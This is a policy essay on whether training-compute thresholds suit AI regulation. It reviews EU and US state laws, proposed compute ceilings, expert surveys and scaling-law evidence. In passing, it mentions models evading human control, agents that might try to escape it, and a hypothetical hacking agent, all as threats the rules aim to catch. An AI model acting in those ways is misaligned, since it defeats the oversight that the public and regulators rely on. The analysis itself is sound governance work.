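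Suppose, for illustration, that a set of tests costs $100,000 and the disaster it might prevent would cost $1 billion, the level at which California's law calls a risk catastrophic. Testing a model is then worth the money if the chance of preventing the disaster is more than 1 in 10,000. The chance is surely lower than that for a small model that sorts invoices, but may well not be for one of the most capable models in the world. A cheap measure that separates the two avoids a lot of unnecessary testing.

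For a disaster a thousand times as costly, the chance needed falls to 1 in 10 million, and it is much harder to be confident that any fairly capable model is below it. The case for a cheap first test is therefore weakest for existential risk, the risk that concerns Osogami. A regulator who worried mainly about extinction would want a low threshold and have to accept many wasted tests.

Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely, without treating a crossed threshold as proof of harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level before starting a full study of ecological risk. The EU's Digital Services Act requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

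Agents make a first test more necessary, because anyone can build several on one model by changing the tools and instructions. A regulator can't use compute to tell these agents apart, just as it couldn't with the two payment agents. But it can use the threshold to decide which models to evaluate, and the results apply in part to every agent built on those models.

### Other quantities a regulator could use

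Heim and Koessler compare training compute with ten other measures. Their ratings, which they call a first pass, are judgements rather than measurements. These are the ratings for compute and two of its rivals:

| Measure | Correlation with risk | Difficulty of evasion | Available before training | Ease of outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | Yes | High |
| Number of parameters | Low to medium | Medium | Yes | High |
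| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | No | Medium |

Parameters are as easy to count as operations, but a developer can change their number without changing the model's capability much. A mixture-of-experts design can add many parameters for little gain. Pruning, which removes parameters after training, can bring a model back under a limit while leaving it almost as capable. Unlike a parameter count, compute also reflects how long the developer trained the model.

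The number of users is a better guide than training compute to some dangers, since a mistake in a popular product harms more people. But it is no help before release, when thieves might already take the model, and it is weak evidence of whether the model will pursue goals that its developer didn't intend. It is also less informative for agents than for chatbots, because one customer can start ten thousand copies of an agent and still count as one user.

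Heim and Koessler don't rate training cost as a separate measure. Cost is closely related to compute, but it also depends on chip rental prices. The final version of SB 1047 applied both tests, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations only if the compute cost more than $100 million. At 4 × 10^14 operations per second, a run just over 10^26 operations meets the cost test when a chip-hour costs more than $1.44. At October 2026 prices, the run would cost well over $100 million and be covered, but at Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million it would be exempt. Whether the law covered a model could therefore depend on chip rental prices that month. Cost can still be useful as a second condition, because it stops a fixed compute threshold from reaching small developers if computation becomes cheap.

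### The expert survey of 2024

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts about compute thresholds directly. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part, or 43.8%. The survey ran from mid-September to mid-October 2024 and contained 98 statements, all of them optional. Participants rated each from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or chose "I don't know". The average ratings for the main statements on compute were:

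| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risks | 1.20 |
| Developers who exceed a compute threshold should carry out more risk assessments | 0.97 |
| They should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
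| There should be at least two levels of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Participants were much keener on thresholds based on capabilities (average score 1.13) and on those based on estimates of risk (1.07). No statement divided them more than the one that some thresholds should use training compute, which had a standard deviation of 0.97, about what would result if half somewhat agreed and half somewhat disagreed. Many had no firm view on the number of thresholds. Asked about having at least two levels, 13.7% answered "I don't know" and 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. Asked about having a single threshold, 12.4% answered "I don't know".

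The strongest result in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the statement began by asserting that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, and participants who accepted that premise had little reason to reject the conclusion. The rating of 0.68 for further scrutiny is more useful evidence, because that is what Heim and Koessler want to use compute for.

On that statement, private-sector participants averaged −0.17 and everyone else 0.79. Companies would bear the cost of the scrutiny, which may explain some of the gap. The groups may also have been as small as 12 and 33 people, since all the private-sector averages that Schuett and colleagues report in this comparison are multiples of one twelfth and all the others are multiples of one thirty-third.

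A public consultation with 45 participants, run alongside the survey, had similar results. Of these participants, 26 (58%) wanted compute thresholds only in combination with other kinds of threshold, 3 (7%) thought compute was enough on its own, and 4 (9%) strongly opposed using it. When an expert group discussed the early survey results in November 2024, some members pointed to a large gap between what people know how to measure and what they would like to measure (OECD, 2025).

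None of the statements addressed whether compute thresholds suit agents. Some participants complained that the focus on models left little room to discuss larger systems or interactions between systems. In the consultation, 11 people raised the autonomy of AI systems and suggested looking for dangerous abilities, such as a system copying itself without human help.

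## What existing laws and proposals make the threshold do

A compute threshold will misjudge some models, and how much that matters depends on what a regulator does with it. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train a general-purpose model that is mediocre and harmless, while another uses only 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that makes an unusually good hacking agent. Any threshold between those totals will catch the harmless model and miss the hacking agent. The first company loses a few days' work if crossing the threshold means filling in a form, but it loses the whole model if crossing it is illegal.

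Under the EU's AI Act, crossing the threshold creates a presumption that the developer can challenge. Of the laws in force, this comes closest to using the threshold as a filter. In California, New York and Illinois, crossing it triggers fixed duties that apply regardless of how the model turns out. Two proposals from 2025 would make the threshold a ceiling on compute.

### The EU's presumption

The AI Act places its heavier duties on developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, which can be well before training ends. It must also evaluate the model, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect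 the model from theft. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developer of the mediocre model could contest the presumption. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for benchmark results or forecasts of them, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the tools they expect the model to use. The developer bears the burden of proof and must fulfil the duties while the Commission decides. The standard for "most advanced" changes over time. The Commission will also consider how far a model's total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so a model at 2 × 10^25 has a better chance of rebutting the presumption than one at 2 × 10^26, which would need very poor benchmark results.

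Under the guidelines, a developer can't cite its precautions to argue that a model poses no systemic risk, so it would probably not help to say that a person approves every payment an agent makes. This rule seems right, because another company could use the same model without requiring that approval.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's level of autonomy and its access to tools. The hacking model at 5 × 10^24 FLOP could come under the heavier duties this way, but only once somebody noticed what it could do, and its developer wouldn't have to notify anyone. The Commission could ask for the developer's test results, unless the model was open-source and exempt from the duty to provide them.

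Developers must generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities towards the 10^25 threshold, not only the main training run. If a developer generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the operations used to generate all 100 count. Developers don't have to count safety tests, failed experiments or, in distillation, the training of the larger "teacher" model that a smaller model learns to imitate.

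That last exclusion can make a large difference. Suppose Llama 3.1 405B generates a trillion tokens of private training text for a student model with 8 billion parameters. Generating the text takes about 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which counts toward the student's total, and training the student on it takes another 4.8 × 10^22. The total is about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold, because it excludes the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama.

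The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30% of the reported estimate, so a developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used almost 1.2 × 10^25. This error is tolerable when the threshold creates a presumption that both sides can revisit, but it would be harder to accept if the threshold separated legal from illegal training.

### Fixed duties in three American states

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three set their thresholds at 10^26 operations. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* points out that President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required developers to report to the federal government at the same figure. A newer federal order sets up a voluntary scheme and has the director of the National Security Agency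 set the threshold, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

| | EU AI Act | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Annual revenue above which heavier duties apply | None set | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
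| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |
| Developer can contest coverage by showing that the model is less capable | Yes | No | No | No |

The Californian law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines anyone who trains a model above the threshold as a "frontier developer". The developer must publish a short report when it releases the model, with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. These duties would be a minor nuisance for the company with the mediocre model, and they are light enough to impose without strong evidence of danger.

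A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, what it does about them, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The compute threshold therefore only identifies the companies that must set and publish their own capability thresholds.

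New York's heavier duties are similar, but the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also bars a large developer from operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement and renews it at least every two years. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois also requires annual audits by an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both start in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

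The three definitions make no exception for a harmless model above the compute threshold or a dangerous one below it. A company whose only model was the hacking model would have no obligations under these laws. California and Illinois encourage reports of critical incidents with smaller models, but only from developers that also have a model above the threshold. California's legislators dropped models below the compute threshold from SB 53 to meet objections, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definitions.

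California can still change the threshold, but slowly. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the Legislature. It must prefer definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can check. These criteria nearly match the practical advantages of compute, so the department will probably keep it. The listed considerations don't include how closely a definition tracks actual danger.

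The number of models above the compute threshold is likely to grow quickly. According to Crowell & Moring, only a handful exceed 10^26 operations today, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If so, a threshold meant for the most advanced models will soon cover many that are well behind them. The revenue threshold will spare small companies the heavier duties, but it won't exempt large companies' older models.

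### A company that fine-tunes someone else's model

Training compute is harder to count for agents, because the company that builds an agent has often done only a small part of its training. For example, a retailer with $2 billion in revenue might download an open model that another company trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The retailer then trains the model to handle refunds, using another 10^24 FLOP for about $1.9 million at October 2026 rental prices, and connects it to the payment system. Does California's law apply to the retailer?

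SB 53 counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so the refund model's total is 1.21 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model. But the duties fall on frontier developers, and the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. If the original company's operations count towards what the retailer used, the retailer is a large frontier developer and must publish a safety framework. If only the retailer's own operations count, it has used 1% of the threshold and has no duties under the law.

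New York copied this wording. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits the phrase about what the person has used from its definition of a frontier developer. This makes cumulative counting a little more plausible there but doesn't settle the question. An earlier draft said that the original developer was not responsible for a version modified by an unaffiliated person, and that the modifier was a frontier developer if it met the definition with respect to that version. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) deleted both statements in May.

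*California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) explains that both readings have awkward results. Airbnb uses Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service, cumulative counting could make Airbnb a frontier developer. Without cumulative counting, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could offer models close to the frontier with little oversight. Alibaba didn't disclose how much compute it used to train Qwen, so neither Airbnb nor a regulator could look up the total.

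The gap is worse when neither company crosses the threshold alone. In a variant of the example, the open model took 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the retailer spends about $57 million to add 3 × 10^25. The finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but if each company answers only for the compute it used, no one has any duties.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, by contrast, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In the first version of the example, a third is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than the retailer's 10^24, so only the original developer has duties for the model. In the second, a third is about 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, and the retailer has used more than that, so it takes on those duties.

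| Rule | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, plus 10^24 of fine-tuning | 8 × 10^25 FLOP, plus 3 × 10^25 of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| State laws, if counted cumulatively | Original developer and retailer | Retailer only |
| State laws, if each company counts its own | Original developer only | Nobody |
| EU guidelines | Original developer only | Original developer and retailer |

The EU's rule is the clearest, but a company that can't find out or estimate the original total must instead use a third of the general threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. Oddly, a retailer that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the larger model would therefore be responsible only if it didn't know the original total. SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, had a fixed threshold. According to the California Assembly's analysis, it would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3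 × 10^25 operations.

Curl suggests that California count compute cumulatively but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. This would exempt Airbnb regardless of what its agent can do. Curl also says the Department of Technology can update the definition, but the law only allows it to recommend changes. Unless the Legislature acts, the courts will probably have to choose between the readings.

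It is also unclear what the original developer owes when someone else changes its model. Out of Control's *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the law, raises the question of whether that developer would have to update its public report for a modification it may never hear about. This is probably less of a problem than it looks, because the duty arises when a frontier developer releases a modified version, and here the retailer releases it.

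All these rules concern training, so none would apply to a retailer that only connected the unchanged model to its payment system. In New York, companies that only build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Yet the retailer's agent might be just as capable of paying refunds to a fraudster.

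### Inference compute and autonomy in these laws

None of the four laws' thresholds includes the operations a model performs while in use. The AI Act counts operations used in activities meant to improve a model before release, so the Commission includes those for generating private training text but not those for answering customers. The state laws count the original training run and later modifications. An agent's total is therefore the same under all four laws whether it works on a task for a minute or a month.

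The three state laws don't define an agent either. California and New York describe an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", but the level doesn't affect whether the law covers it. Autonomy matters more in the definition of catastrophic risk, which is nearly identical in all three states. The definition includes help with weapons, a model evading human control, and cyberattacks or acts equivalent to crimes such as theft that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A large developer above the threshold must therefore consider what its model might do as an agent. The definition excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the harm. Lawyers could dispute how this exception applies to agents, because an agent's tools and instructions are other software.

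### Two proposed ceilings

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system to prevent training runs above a limit. The paper doesn't commit to a number, but it cites examples from existing policy discussions of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. That speed is roughly the peak of 100,000 H100s, and a cluster running at it would finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 28 hours. A cluster one hundredth the size would finish the same run in just under four months, so a limit on speed would not be enough without a limit on total compute.

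Al Ramiah and colleagues propose enforcing the limit by building caps on operations into chips and making some chips depend on a licence to keep running. They also propose registering chips, checking who buys them, and restricting exports and production. An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, because better methods will reduce the compute needed for a given capability.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out a stricter scheme. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their agreement, which the United States and China would lead, has these limits:

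| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Further training of existing models | At most 10^23 FLOP |
| Chips outside monitored sites | No more than the equivalent of 16 H100s in one place |

The ban would have stopped several models that people already use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the limit. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous level of capability, and they would rather set the limit too low than too high. They would also restrict research into better training methods, because it could make a model trained below the limit dangerous.

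The hacking model, at 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be legal under a limit of 10^25 FLOP but illegal under the treaty. Both ceilings would forbid the mediocre model. Cohen and colleagues' proposed ban is narrower because it covers only long-term planning agents.

The limit of 16 chips shows how low a cap must be to be enforceable. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 16 H100s would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where approval is required, and about five years to reach 10^24, where training is forbidden. The limit would therefore make a forbidden run very slow, but it wouldn't stop someone from breaking the approval rule.

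Finding people who exceed the limit is much harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and concludes that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the threshold falls. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the same useful speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about three days and one of 10^25 in a month. A data centre just below that size could therefore exceed either ceiling quickly without being reliably detected.

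Inspectors would have other sources of information, such as sales records and whistleblowers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They also expect that governments could track new chips reliably, because few factories make them. The hardest task would then be to find the chips that people already had when the agreement began. The number of those chips is limited, but it grows with every year of unregulated sales.

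Even if perfectly enforced, the treaty would leave many agents unrestricted because it lets people keep using existing models. Someone could still connect one to a bank account or run thousands of copies. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes limiting the computation used to run AI as well as to train it.

### Whether compute can decide what may go ahead

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) objects to using compute as a risk acceptance criterion, which sets the conditions under which an organisation will accept a risk and which the paper distinguishes from a filter. Under American aviation's criterion, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. That criterion limits the chance of harm directly, whereas a compute ceiling limits an input, more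 like a ban on aircraft above a certain weight. Such a ban would prevent some crashes, but it would also ground safe large aircraft and let dangerous small ones fly.

Koessler and colleagues call training compute a "very imperfect proxy for risk" and would use it only to choose models for further scrutiny. They would use capability tests to decide when a developer must add safeguards before going ahead, because capabilities are more closely tied to risk. Risk estimates would be better still in principle, but they are too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using them mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

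Al Ramiah and colleagues reply that AI is not like aviation. Engineers know how aircraft fail and have long records of accidents, while advanced AI systems are new and may fail in ways that nobody can predict. A test for dangerous capabilities can cover only dangers that someone has thought of. They conclude that compute is the more practical basis for a pause, since regulators can act on it before a dangerous capability appears.

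They are right that passing a set of tests doesn't prove a model safe. But a ceiling protects against an unforeseen danger only if the danger requires more compute than the ceiling allows. Below the ceiling, it gives no more protection than having no tests, and the hacking model could pass unexamined under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP. Koessler and colleagues' objection holds against any rule that treats staying below the ceiling as proof of safety, but it is weaker against a ceiling meant only to stop developers from going further until people understand the risks better.

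Whether such a pause is worthwhile depends mostly on the size of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. If the chance is close to that, a pause is worthwhile even if it blocks many harmless models. A ceiling is much harder to justify for harms around California's catastrophic level, from which society could recover.

Someone would still have to choose the ceiling. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering it whenever a new model matches earlier performance with less compute. The panel would establish this by testing a broad range of capabilities. If a model equalled the previous best with a quarter of the compute, for example, a ceiling of 10^25 might fall to 2.5 × 10^24. They reject capability tests as the main basis for a pause, but they would still rely on them to adjust the ceiling, and they admit that it would need a substantial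 safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

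## Whether training compute still tracks capability

A panel that lowers a compute ceiling as methods improve has to know how much capability a given amount of training compute now produces. For some years, scaling laws made this fairly predictable, at least among models built in the same way. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts a model's performance from its compute, its size and the amount of training text.

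### Why compute was a fair predictor

The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who published it in 2022. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of how fast training methods improve, takes it as a starting point:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is error that no amount of training can remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms are error that shrinks as the model and its training text grow.

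A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, would have an avoidable error of about 0.05 + 0.08 = 0.13. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same text would have about 0.17 + 0.08, which comes to 0.26 when the terms are added before rounding. The larger model takes about 50 times as much compute and has half the avoidable error. If a developer divides its compute well between model size and training text, the formula implies that ten times as much compute cuts the avoidable error by about 30%.

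Formulas that predict a model's loss from its training compute have worked well in practice. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes predicting the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. A regulator who knows only the FLOP total can therefore make a decent guess at the loss, provided the developer used the same design, training method and kind of data as the runs used to fit the formula. Particular skills are harder to predict from loss, as GPT-3's abrupt improvement at arithmetic showed.

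Even with a fixed training recipe, developers don't always use compute in the way that reduces loss most. Patel and Han (*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, 2026) say that leading developers train models on up to 100 times the optimal amount of text for their size, because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run than a large one trained for less time. The small model is less capable than one that used the same training compute optimally.

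### Better methods and better data

Training methods change every year. This was part of Sara Hooker's early case against compute thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast, so fixed thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk.

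One of her examples was Falcon 180B, a 2023 model that Llama 3 8B outperformed a year later at less than a twentieth of the size. The gap in compute is narrower because Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. By the 6ND formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 3.8 × 10^24, so the better model used about a fifth of the compute.

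This comparison is good evidence that a fixed threshold goes out of date. But the two models come from different years, so it doesn't show whether the largest training runs in a given year still produce the most capable models.

Patel and Han tried to measure how much of the progress came from data and how much from everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text, then trained small models using various combinations of the two. They tested the models on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the six years, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

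The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, so it is reasonable to multiply them, which gives a 44-fold gain over six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. The gain for the largest models could be smaller or larger. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection helps large models less, because such models have room to learn from poor text as well. But the experiment used only public methods, and its scale of 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of the threshold in the American state laws. Some of the most valuable inventions of the period also made very large training runs possible, a benefit that would not show up in a test on small models.

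Other estimates are higher. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year, with a range of about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. The paper also cites an earlier finding of nine months for image recognition.

### What developers add after pretraining

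Those estimates cover pretraining. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, for example by rewarding it for fixing a program. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

A score of this kind puts models that took different tests on a single scale. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* describes one method, which rates each model's capability and each test's difficulty, much as chess sites rate both players and puzzles.

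*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, apart from one larger model, GPT-4.5. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens during that period, which may have distorted the comparison, but the distortion would have to be large to hide three years of steady improvement.

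This counts heavily against Heim and Koessler's preference for measuring only pretraining compute. It is weaker evidence against measuring all training compute, because the comparison omits the compute used for o3's reinforcement learning. If that amount was large, total training compute may have risen along with capability. Part of o3's advantage also comes from reasoning at length when it runs, which training compute doesn't include.

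Reinforcement learning improves some abilities more than others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three of four measures of progress sped up around the time developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning and long reasoning. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. In that test, a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on. By contrast, developers now train models specifically to use tools and finish long tasks, as agents must. A FLOP of that training probably adds more to an agent's abilities than a FLOP of pretraining, yet a compute threshold counts them equally.

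Distillation from a larger model can take even less compute. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training an open model with 32 billion parameters in two ways. The model scored 47% on a hard mathematics exam after extensive reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was trained instead on about 800,000 examples prepared with DeepSeek's larger R1 model. The EU's rules would not count the compute used to train R1 toward the smaller model's total.

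### What the laboratories disclosed in late 2026

Large AI companies usually keep secret how much compute they use for training, so outsiders have had to guess. According to a correction that Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Anthropic added that future models would be much bigger.

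On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, some with considerably less. They included some models that had advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss highly capable models. He said that an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already fallen outside the rules because they relied on that threshold.

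McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and did not explain how he had counted. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, he later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. It is unclear whether it also includes compute used to train teacher models. This could matter a good deal if Vladimir Nesov is right in his guess, in the same thread, that one of the Opus models learned partly from a larger Claude. Nesov also points out that "most" means the very largest models, such as Fable, could still exceed 10^26.

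Even on a cautious reading, some models that advanced the frontier in 2026 were below California's threshold. The disclosure also worries backslashN because it suggests that an international compute ceiling would be harder to enforce. A data centre with 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can reliably spot, would take 9.5 months to perform 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the compute required to a third, it would take a little over three months. Nesov is less alarmed, because the most dangerous abilities may still need the largest runs.

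OpenAI's figures are harder to interpret. In November, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), reported the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. The loss measures how well each model predicts the same unseen code from the company's own software. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed the figures for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

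A scaling law would not predict this if compute had kept growing at a steady rate, because progress should then slow down. If each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the remaining avoidable error, the first removes 30% of the original error, the second 21% and the third 15%. Either OpenAI's methods improved sharply, or it began to use much more compute, or both.

The loss figures can't show whether the recent, steeper fall in loss reflects a lasting change in the pace of research, because they don't include the compute used to train each model. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) prefers a mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of research and spare computing capacity at once. That seems at least as likely as a lasting change. If it is right, the steeper trend should not be extended far into the future,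 and some of the recent fall in loss came from more compute.

OpenAI's models became much more capable while their pretraining loss was almost flat. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, two indices of overall capability stayed on their old trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the mismatch, METR's researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use additional output. Heim and Koessler's argument links compute to loss and loss to capability, and the second link now looks about as doubtful as the first.

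### How fast a fixed threshold goes out of date

If methods become r times as efficient each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C / r^t operations after t years. At a threefold gain each year, a capability that needed 10^26 FLOP needs 10^26 / 9, or about 1.1 × 10^25, two years later. The rate makes a large difference:

| Gain in efficiency per year | Compute needed after two years, starting from 10^26 FLOP | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
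|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han's results, combined) | 2.8 × 10^25 | 3.6 years |
| 2.8-fold (halving every eight months) | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10-fold (hypothetical) | 10^24 | 1 year |

The last row is there because AI systems are beginning to do some of the research into better methods. McCandlish expects this to speed up progress even if training runs don't get much larger.

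The executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and New York and Illinois will start to apply the same threshold in January 2027. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 will take about 3.1 × 10^24 in January 2027, which is below even the EU's threshold. If it falls by a factor of 1.9 each year, the same capability will take about 1.3 × 10^25.

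Compute thresholds still have some use despite this calculation, because large developers benefit from better methods too. A company that uses ten times as much compute as its rivals, with equally good methods, will probably be the first to build a model with some new and dangerous ability. A high threshold would catch that model but miss the cheaper ones that reach the same level two or three years later, when many more people can afford to train them. How bad that is depends on the danger. Defenders may have used the time to prepare for a hacking agent, but two years' warning helps much less against an agent that tries to escape human control, since each later model of this kind is another chance for an escape to succeed.

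McCandlish's disclosure weakens even the more modest claim. If frontier models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP while weaker models elsewhere were trained with more, the first model with a dangerous ability might not come from the largest training run.

### The dispute over 10^25

The simplest remedy is a lower threshold. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes duties for developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Under the proposal, governments could block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In October the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress based on the framework, according to Bot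 Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

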